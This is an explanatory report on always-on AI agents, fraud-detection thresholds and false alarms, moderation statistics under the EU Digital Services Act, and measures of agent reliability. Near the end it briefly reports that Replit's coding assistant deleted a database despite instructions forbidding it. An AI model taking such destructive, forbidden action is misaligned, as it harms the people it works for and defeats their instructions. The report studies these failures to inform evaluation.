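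Duet's unprompted behaviour is the most clearly described. According to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), it reviews the user's email and calendar each morning, ranks the day's tasks and can draft replies. Later in the day it follows up on threads that have gone quiet. It also checks the connected apps every few hours and contacts the user if it judges that something needs attention.

Duet has no separate charge, but its background work counts towards the same limits as the subscriber's other use of Claude. Anthropic says in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* that checking more often would use up this allowance much faster. Duet runs on Opus 5.5, which has a list price of $4 per million tokens read. If each check read 20,000 tokens, half-hourly checks would cost about $115 a month, nearly six times the $20 price of the Pro plan that includes Duet.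 A check every four hours would cost about $14 a month. Anthropic's own costs are presumably below its list prices, and cached text is cheaper, but it could hardly offer half-hourly checks with this model for $20 a month.

The other three seem to do more of their work on request, at least as Shivam describes them in *Chatbots to always-on AI*. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 applications and keeps working on a project after the user leaves. Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* adds that dots pursue goals across workplace apps such as Slack and Teams. Muse opens websites, fills in forms and remembers details about its user for later tasks. Spark works across Gmail, Docs and Sheets, and can keep a document or calendar up to date under a standing instruction. A standing instruction fits the definition of a continuous agent better than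 a project does, because each new email can start more work without another request.

Dots come only with OpenAI's Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, according to Engadget. Muse has a free tier, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* notes, and this has helped it spread. On 18 September it overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). Reuters puts its downloads in the millions. Many people evidently wanted to try Muse, but these figures don't measure how many kept using it or how often it completed their requests.

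The companies have admitted some weaknesses. Anthropic says Duet can misjudge urgency and is less effective at personal errands such as booking tickets. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* adds that Duet can miss updates between checks. Muse could not complete some tasks that required a phone call, so Meta has been testing a service in which a human contractor takes over the call. This may satisfy the customer, but the contractor's wages add to the cost of the task.

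### Watching, preparing and acting

The simplest use of a continuous agent is monitoring. According to Quartz (2026), Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, has an ambient mode that points out relevant news from elsewhere in the organisation and follows up on stalled threads. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* suggests a weekly compliance scan. Such work requires little more than read access and a timer that runs the agent often enough.

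Even letting an agent only read messages carries risks. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that some security professionals advise users to limit what they share with these agents. It is also hard to judge how well an agent monitors a mailbox, because its owner sees every needless alert but would have to read the whole mailbox to find the messages it wrongly ignored.

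An agent can prepare work, such as draft replies, payroll or a sales forecast, so that it is partly done by the time somebody looks at it. To do this, the agent also needs to know its owner's preferences and past decisions and have somewhere to keep unfinished files. OpenAI advertises a demonstration in which a persistent agent helps investigate an outage at two in the morning. The demonstration ends with a reviewed fix.

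Someone has to review the agent's output, and their time can easily cost more than the inference. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour and the morning brief and drafts take ten minutes to read, that comes to $5 a day, against $1.92 for half-hourly runs at $2 per million tokens. The agent has to save more than ten minutes a day to be worth having. Checking takes longer when the owner sees only the result. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps* notes that users of the preview cannot watch Duet's browser or take control of it. If Duet collects prices from ten websites, the owner may have to visit those sites to check the prices.

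An agent that acts on the outside world needs all five parts of the architecture, especially enforceable permissions and protection against duplicates. For the most consequential tasks, Duet, Muse and Spark prepare an action and a person approves it. Duet can pay through the digital wallets Link and Shop Pay and send contracts for signature, but it asks its owner before it sends, pays, signs or deletes. Muse and Spark ask before they spend money or send an email.

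Companies give agents more independence where they can write down the limits in advance. For example, a scheduled agent can copy data from one system to another every night. Claude Ship, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, reviews and repairs proposed software changes and approves those that a team's policy allows. Software teams can usually reverse a bad change, so software changes are a safer place to start than payments.

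A user can let an agent read their own mailbox without asking anyone else, but an agent that shops on a company's site also needs that company's permission. Amazon has blocked Muse from its marketplace, calling it an unauthorised agent and objecting to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputes the security concerns and says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. IBTimes Australia reports that Yelp and Delta Air Lines have also moved to block agents.

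## Decisions on every transaction, and why rare events produce false alarms

When a shopping agent does reach a checkout, another automated system checks its payment. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, scores the likelihood that a malicious bot is making a purchase. A shop can use the score to refuse automated orders for limited-edition goods, as Bakouch explains in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*. Stripe's Radar software also scores every payment for fraud, whoever makes it, and these scores lead to millions of small decisions. Because almost all the payments are honest, even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

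### The stages of a decision

Suppose a woman who usually spends about €40 at a time orders a €2,000 wedding ring online. Her bank first applies fixed rules, which reject clear cases such as an expired card or one reported stolen. Rules are fast and cost almost nothing. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes a system that checks thousands of rules in tens of milliseconds and runs several models in parallel on every transaction.

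A small, fast model then scores the payment. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, then approves it, blocks it or sends it for an additional security check. The ring's price raises the estimated risk of fraud, though delivery to her home address might lower it. Rare, expensive purchases cause many false alarms in current models, as Flinter notes in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (2026).

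If the score is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, the software can escalate the payment to a stronger model or a person instead of deciding it automatically. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Design a Fraud Detection System*, an unsigned study guide on handbook-hld.pages.dev, describes each stage as settling most of the cases it receives and passing on only the ambiguous ones. A larger model could read the jeweller's website, and a person could phone the customer. Human screening is still common. Visa and the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* surveyed 1,278 people who handle payments and fraud for online merchants. On average, the merchants' staff screened 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and rejected 18% of the orders they screened.

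The cost of a cascade depends mostly on how many cases reach a person. Suppose the small model costs a thousandth of a cent per payment, the larger model costs half a cent per payment and runs on one in 100, and human review costs $1 per payment and is needed for one in 2,000. The average cost is then 0.056 cents per payment, and human review accounts for almost nine-tenths of it.

After each decision, the software logs the inputs, the score and the action it took. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, requires a record of this kind for content moderation, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) considers it the most developed one that exists. A platform that removes a post or restricts an account must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision.

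A bank's log must also include each transaction's eventual outcome, which can take months to arrive. According to the study guide, a cardholder's dispute takes 30 to 180 days to reach the system, so a model trained today learns little from this month's fraud.

If the bank blocks the woman's payment for the ring and she phones to complain, the bank can release the payment and log the block as a mistake. If she pays with another card instead, the block stays in the log as a prevented fraud.

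### Where a language model fits

A language model is usually too slow to judge a payment at checkout. It writes one token at a time, so at 100 tokens a second it could write only ten tokens in the 100 milliseconds Radar takes for the whole decision, even if it read the case instantly. That is enough for a one-word verdict, but not for reasoning about the evidence or looking anything up. Mastercard advertises an average of 100 to 120 milliseconds for a cloud service that handles more than 150 billion transactions a year. The company's new foundation model predicts transactions much as a language model predicts words, but Mastercard trains it on tables of payments instead of text.

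Cost is less of an obstacle. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, uses figures from payment companies across the European Economic Area. In 2024, 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments on cards issued there were fraudulent, or 0.015%. The average fraudulent payment was €76, so fraud cost about 1.2 cents for every payment made, fraudulent or not. An expensive model at half a cent per payment would cost more than a third of that amount, so it would have to prevent a great deal of extra fraud to be worthwhile. A cheap model at 0.02 cents per payment would cost less than 2% of it. A bank could afford to run the cheap model on every payment if the model answered in time.

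Language models are more practical for slower decisions. Before a platform approves a new merchant, for example, Stripe can check the merchant's website for signs of fraud, such as luxury goods at implausibly low prices or a misspelled brand name in the address. The platform can then approve the merchant or flag it for manual review, and a few minutes' delay matters little. Bakouch also describes a score for how likely a payment is to be disputed, which lets a shop refund it after it goes through but before a dispute.

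Email can also wait longer than a card payment. Abnormal, an email security company, runs an agent that investigates messages and decides whether each is a threat. It supplements the company's older detection system and is meant to catch unusual attacks that system misses. The first version made a few model and tool calls and returned a verdict. The current one can consult several internal services and choose what to examine next. Abnormal says all its agents together perform tens of thousands of security tasks a day, far fewer than the number of transactions the payment networks handle.

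A longer investigation is more likely to fail partway, so developers have to decide in advance what happens when evidence is missing. Abnormal's agent may have to withhold its verdict if an essential service does not respond, but it can continue without a less important one. A payment system needs a similar default for when a model's result arrives too late. Approving the payment may let fraud through, while blocking it will usually turn away an honest customer.

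### From a sample to every case

A company that could not afford to read all its customer chats or insurance claims could still have staff check a sample. Like the clothing site's random checks, sampling measures a problem but does little to stop it, since staff who check one payment in a hundred can catch only about 1% of the fraud. They would also probably miss a rare pattern, such as a new scam that affects 200 payments in ten million, because it would appear only about twice in a sample of 100,000.

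Examining every case solves both problems, but it repeatedly exposes every honest customer to possible mistakes. If a system wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest payments, someone who makes 300 card payments a year has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block. If it wrongly blocks 1%, the chance is 95%. Both figures assume that mistakes are spread randomly across payments. People with unusual habits, such as frequent travellers, are probably blocked more often than others.

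Fraudsters can also learn from a system that judges everything by the same standard, more easily than they can from random checks. The study guide describes how they test the system with small transactions, work out its thresholds and adapt within days. Companies respond by retraining their models, and faster training helps. When Stripe rebuilt Radar's model in 2022, training time fell by more than 85%, to under two hours, so engineers could try several changes in a working day.

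### Billions of moderation decisions

Content moderation has the best public figures on automated decisions at this scale, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to submit statements of reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* had recorded 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Many came from marketplaces, and unsafe or prohibited products were the second most common violation. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, but that figure does not separate language models from older software.

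It may not be accurate either. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their owner, Meta, describes extensive automated moderation in its separate transparency reports. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation, which the researchers find implausible because X made them on the day users posted the content.

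The totals also differ. TikTok's transparency report lists 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database lists 169 million. For YouTube, excluding advertisements, the report lists 30 million and the database 170,000. The database is therefore good evidence that platforms make a huge number of these decisions, but weak evidence of how many they make without human involvement.

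### Why most alarms are false

Stripe puts online payment fraud at about one payment in a thousand. Take 10 million payments at that rate, and a detector that catches 95% of frauds and clears 99% of honest payments:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Cleared | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 8.7% of the 109,400 alarms are fraud. The detector is wrong about just 1% of honest payments, but there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one, so the false alarms swamp the true ones. In general,

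$$\text{share of alarms that are fraud} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of all payments that are fraudulent, *s* is the share of frauds the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest payments it wrongly flags.

Catching more fraud would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, which would be only 9.1% even if the detector caught every fraud. Clearing more honest payments helps far more. If the detector clears 99.9% of them, false alarms fall to 9,990 and about 49% of alarms are correct.

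The base rate matters just as much, as the same two detectors show when they run on different kinds of payment:

| Payments examined | Base rate | Fraud among alarms, 99% of honest payments cleared | Fraud among alarms, 99.9% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards used in person (EBA and ECB) | 0.003% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Cards used remotely (EBA and ECB) | 0.068% | 6% | 39% |
| Online payments (Stripe) | 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% |
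| Online orders (Visa and the Merchant Risk Council) | 3.5% | 78% | 97% |

The European figures count only frauds that went through, so fraud attempts make up a somewhat larger share of the transactions a detector checks. The 3.5% figure is an average of merchants' survey answers and may include abuses that a bank would not report as payment fraud.

A test on the wrong mix of cases can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a platform tests the first detector on posts that users have reported, 30% of which break the rules. About 98% of its alarms will be right. If the platform then runs it on all posts, of which one in a thousand breaks the rules, more than nine in ten alarms will be wrong, even though the detector is no worse.

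Stripe says that Radar, its fraud detection system, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. About one payment in a thousand is an attempted fraud, so even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* presents the same figure as a correct verdict on 99.9% of legitimate payments, a measure on which software that approved every payment would score 100%.

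Overall accuracy can be similarly misleading when violations are rare. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues list YouTube's figures for user content as 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall, the share of violations that the system catches. If about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, software that never flagged anything would be just as accurate. YouTube's recall may be so low partly because of how the company calculated it. Facebook reports 100% accuracy, to two decimal places, but 52% recall, which means its system misses nearly half of the violations.

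A cascade reduces false alarms because the base rate is much higher in its second stage. Of the 109,400 alarms in the first example, 8.7% are fraud. Suppose a slower model checks them all, confirming 90% of the frauds and clearing 90% of the honest payments. That leaves 18,540 alarms, of which 46% are fraud. Checking the 109,400 alarms at half a cent each costs about $550, compared with $50,000 to run the same model on all 10 million payments. But the second model doesn't receive the 500 frauds that the first one cleared, and it misses another 950, so the cascade catches 85.5% of fraud. The second model also needs information that can reveal the first one's mistakes, as in the clothing listings example.

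### Where to set the threshold

The score at which a company blocks payments is its threshold, and a lower one catches more fraud but blocks more honest customers. For 10 million payments with 10,000 frauds, a single detector might offer these choices:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Fraud among blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
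| Middle | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,990 | 44% |
| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 999 | 83% |

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake, which the viability formula combined into one average loss. Suppose a missed fraud costs €76, the European average, and a wrongful block costs €5 in lost business and annoyance. The mistakes then cost about €538,000 at the low threshold, €202,000 at the middle one and €385,000 at the high one. The low threshold becomes cheapest if a wrongful block costs only €1, and the high one becomes cheapest if it costs €50.

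If blocking a fraud saves €76 and blocking an honest payment costs €5, it is worth blocking a payment only if its chance of being fraudulent is above about 6%. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 1,500 more frauds but blocks 89,910 more honest payments, so fewer than 2% of the additional blocks are fraud, too few to justify the change. Of all the payments the low threshold blocks, 8.7% are fraud, but that average includes the frauds the middle threshold would have caught anyway, so a company that looked only at the average would set its threshold too low.

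This is also why an extra security check is useful. If the annoyance of asking a customer for a code is equivalent to a 20-cent loss, and the code reliably stops the fraud, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.3%. The ring buyer would have to type in a code, but her purchase would go through.

Whoever sets the threshold rarely bears all of these costs, so a threshold that suits them may be wrong for others. If a bank blocks a legitimate payment, the shop loses the sale, and if it misses a fraud, the cardholder may bear part of the loss. The EBA and ECB report that payment users bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024.

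A better model can reduce missed fraud or false alarms without increasing the other. Stripe now builds custom models that use a shop's own data, such as its customers' loyalty status. Bakouch says they detect at least 15% more fraud for early adopters with no increase in false alarms, though this is Stripe's claim about its own product.

### What appeals and outcomes leave out

To choose a threshold well, a company has to know how many honest customers it blocks, but its records may not show this. Banks usually discover missed fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge. A blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute, so the bank learns of its mistake only if the customer complains. Many customers use another card instead, according to Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026).

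Estimates of false alarms therefore vary widely. Stripe puts its rate at 0.1% of legitimate payments, while 65% of merchants in the Visa survey put theirs between 2% and 10%. The merchants' figures may also include errors from their own rules and staff. The consultancy Datos Insights estimates that false declines cost $213 billion worldwide in 2025, a figure that depends on a guess about how many declined payments were legitimate.

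Claims about prevented fraud have the same weakness. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* credits Radar with blocking $110 billion of fraud in 2025. Because those payments were blocked, nobody could observe whether they would have turned out to be fraudulent. The total may also count the same purchase ten times if a thief tried it ten times.

These gaps can also make the next model worse. If a bank treats every blocked payment as fraud and trains a new model on its log, the model learns to associate buying wedding rings with fraud. It then blocks more of these purchases, which are also logged as fraud and used to train later models.

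Appeals against moderation decisions provide some outcomes, but only for the decisions that users appeal. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate seems to have been higher recently. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally on a personal website of the platforms' official reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025, of which 39.1% succeeded at least in part. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. Some reversals may not correct mistakes, since a seller can get a listing restored by adding a missing document.

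The reversal rate of four in ten appeals probably overstates how often platforms misjudge posts, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Dividing reversals by all decisions gives too low a figure, because it counts every decision that nobody appealed as correct. TikTok received about 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them. Those 7.1 million or so reversals are 2.8% of the 259 million actions in its own report.

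TikTok also reports that 97.6% of the content its automated systems flag breaks the rules, which implies that 2.4% of the flags are wrong. The reversals alone exceed that share, and they exclude mistakes that nobody appealed. That error rate is probably too low, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same decisions and some complaints come from people whose reports TikTok rejected.

Very few users take their case to an independent body. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints, and 85.5% of those decided went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, disagreed with platforms 59% of the time when it could review the content. Part of the gap between these rates may come from cases where the content was unavailable. Users who go to these bodies have already lost one appeal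 and chosen to continue, so their success rate is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

Platforms can also discourage complaints. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in that half-year for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. Many of those complaints may well have been baseless, but the threat of suspension could also deter people with valid complaints.

A bank can measure its false alarms by releasing a small random share of the payments it would have blocked and waiting for disputes. At the low threshold, if the bank released 1,000 such payments, it would let through about 87 frauds, costing about €6,600, and would learn the share of false alarms to within about two percentage points. A platform can have reviewers recheck a random sample of removed posts. Violations that the software missed are much harder to count, because nobody receives a statement of reasons for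 a post that stays up. If a platform's detector performed like the one in the first example, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 cleared posts to find one violation.

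## Why a high average score does not make a system reliable

Suppose a platform learns that its detector misjudges one post in a hundred. From that average, a user can't tell whether the same post would get the same verdict tomorrow, and the platform can't tell whether the mistakes are mostly trivial. Reliability covers how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are.

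Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right, capability is the hardest work it can sometimes do, and uptime is the share of time it responds at all. A refund agent could score well on all three, answering every request within a second and deciding 90% of claims correctly, yet approve a claim on Monday that it would have refused on Tuesday. Uptime is the easiest of the three to monitor because people notice an outage at once, whereas a wrong refund looks like any other refund.

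In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. Failure is hard to define for agents, since one that refunds the right amount but skips the identity check has arguably failed. Operating conditions are also hard to describe, because customers can type anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures several kinds of behaviour instead of estimating one probability of failure.

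### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to show that a system is dependable.

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of time and money each time it repeats a task under the same conditions.

Robustness is whether the agent keeps working despite changes that shouldn't matter. A customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a database might return dates in a new format, or a tool might not respond the first time.

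An agent is predictable if its stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. That confidence should be calibrated, so that when the agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The agent should also report higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, which is called discrimination. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

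The fourth dimension is the severity of failures, which the researchers call safety. They compare two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. In the viability formula, these agents have the same error rate *e* but very different losses *L*.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

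To measure consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task *t*. A task adds most to the score when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and adds nothing when the agent succeeds half the time.

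Suppose an airline tests two agents on ten kinds of refund request. The steady agent always gets nine right and the tenth wrong, so every term in the sum is 1 and the agent scores 1. The erratic agent succeeds nine times in ten on every kind of request, so every term is (1.8 − 1)² and the agent scores 0.64. The average chance that two runs of the same task end differently is (1 − *C*)/2.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
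|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance that two runs of a task disagree | 0% | 18% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 90% | almost 100% |
| Success in all eight attempts | 90% | 43% |

The steady agent is easier to manage. Once the airline discovers which kind of request the agent gets wrong, it can send those requests to a person and let the agent handle the rest. The erratic agent can get any kind of request wrong, so no kind can safely go unchecked. However, repetition helps the erratic agent more. If its errors are independent, running it three times on each request and taking the majority verdict raises its accuracy to 97%, whereas the steady agent would give the same wrong answer three times.

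A model can also get a high consistency score by always failing. If a model never solves a task, its score for that task is 1. If a new model solves the same task 70% of the time, the score falls to 0.16, even though the new model is better.

The last two rows of the table show what researchers call pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Pass@k suits software repairs that automatic tests can check. An agent that pays suppliers every morning needs a high pass^k because every attempt moves money.

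Real agents tend to fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on simulated customer service for a shop. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all eight attempts at a task only 25% of the time. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight only 2% of the time. So it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

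Ten runs of a task are too few for a good estimate of pass^8. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and only one of these sets has no failures, so the standard estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But with a true success rate of 80%, that chance would be 17%, and one more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate to 20%.

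### How 15 models performed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds into a short answer.

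Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers reworded each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, to see whether accuracy fell. One test gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, and another changed field names and date formats. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to search the records for broken rules, such as wrong refunds or skipped identity checks.

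Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It leaves out severity because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

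Recent models broke fewer rules and were noticeably better calibrated. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Most models also handled injected faults and changed formats well.

Outcomes remained inconsistent from run to run, even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage in an airline booking system, which allows only a few valid actions, but can send an agent on a completely different search on the open web.

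Although calibration had improved, all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, picking their highest-confidence answers worked no better than picking answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, an airline that sent low-confidence cases to staff would therefore have caught few more mistakes than if it had chosen the cases at random.

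### How far to trust the results

The slow rise in overall reliability may understate the progress, because scores for coping with faults were already near their maximum and had little room to improve. Weak models can also score well on consistency by always failing, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this is why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which recommends similar measures for financial firms, keeps them separate and has testers set minimum results before the runs begin, so that a firm can't choose its standards after seeing how its agent performed.

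Other choices may make the agents look more reliable than they are. The researchers set the models to avoid random variation in their text where possible, but a company might need some variation to get the best accuracy. A test of five runs also overstates the reliability of an erratic agent, because the agent will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by luck. The erratic refund agent, whose true score is 0.64, would score about 0.71 on average in such a test.

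More runs would fix that last problem but wouldn't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate these two sources of uncertainty in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Repeating a task reduces the noise in its measured success rate but gives no information about tasks outside the test. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90% of all possible airline tasks and always fails on the rest. If it were tested on 26 tasks chosen at random, its measured accuracy would typically be off by about six percentage points, however many times it repeated them. Repetition also can't correct the result if the chosen tasks are unlike the real work.

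The study also covers only two sets of tasks, each run in a single surrounding program, and the same models might behave differently in other software. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the rule violations. The researchers left out deliberate attacks, which a public-facing agent will encounter. The newest model in the study predates Claude Opus 5.5, so the results don't show how reliable the agents now on sale are.

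### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

As long as models make mistakes, two of them can have the same accuracy while one fails on a known set of cases and the other fails unpredictably. A model that was always right might make all these measures unnecessary, because it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep designing harder tasks.

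The reply is convincing for agents that succeed 60% or even 90% of the time, but it gets weaker as accuracy rises, at least for consistency. An agent with 99% accuracy has a consistency score of at least 0.96, so steady and erratic agents with that accuracy score almost the same. A consistency score therefore adds little for a bank whose model judges 99.9% of payments correctly.

High accuracy makes failures rarer but doesn't limit the damage from each one. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks might misspell a name, or it might delete a database, as the software company Replit's coding assistant did despite instructions forbidding it. High accuracy can also make failures more dangerous if the owner stops checking the agent's work.

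The researchers agree that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor one. But it is hard to think of a reason to want variety in how a system handles refunds.

### Why identical inputs can get different answers

Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

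Language models often give different responses to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which Qwen3 received the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

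The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The probabilities for one customer's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. This rarely matters when one token is far more likely than the others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the variation is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can reverse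 their order, and the rest of the output may then differ because each token depends on the ones before it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of chips can also change the answer, especially in models that write out long reasoning first.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the system always do the additions in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. For the clothing site, the slowdown would probably add less than a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each listing. But a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't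 make this change itself.

Suppose two passengers with the same fare and circumstances ask for refunds on the same cancelled flight. If the model assigns almost equal probability to "approve" and "refuse", the load on the server could determine which passenger gets the money. Two runs of an agent can diverge at more points. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer service agent in which a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation. The next step then starts from different information, and the two cases can have very different outcomes.

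Rabanser and colleagues use the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five. Two passengers with identical cases would get different decisions 48% of the time. A passenger who asked again after each refusal would have a 94% chance of approval within three tries, so the agent would reward persistence over merit. The airline could prevent this by saving the first decision and reopening it only for new evidence or a proper appeal, but the first decision would still depend partly on luck.

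Fixing the order of the additions wouldn't guarantee equal treatment either. It makes the model give the same answer to identical text, but two passengers will describe their cases in different words, and the wording may affect the answer. To test for this, the airline would have to reword a sample of requests without changing the facts and count how often the verdict changes. A model that passes may still be wrong and refuse both passengers for the same bad reason.

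### The cost of proving a low error rate

Even a consistent system needs evidence that its errors are rare, and that evidence gets expensive quickly. If a system's true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *e*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives

$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So if a company checks *n* random decisions and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. It cannot say that the rate is zero. With reviewers who take two minutes per case and cost $30 an hour, the bill looks like this:

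| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all without error | Hours of review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | $300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | $300,000 |

The review in the last row would take one full-time reviewer more than five years. Even at that error rate, a system that judges a million payments a day would get ten wrong every day, so the standard isn't unreasonably strict.

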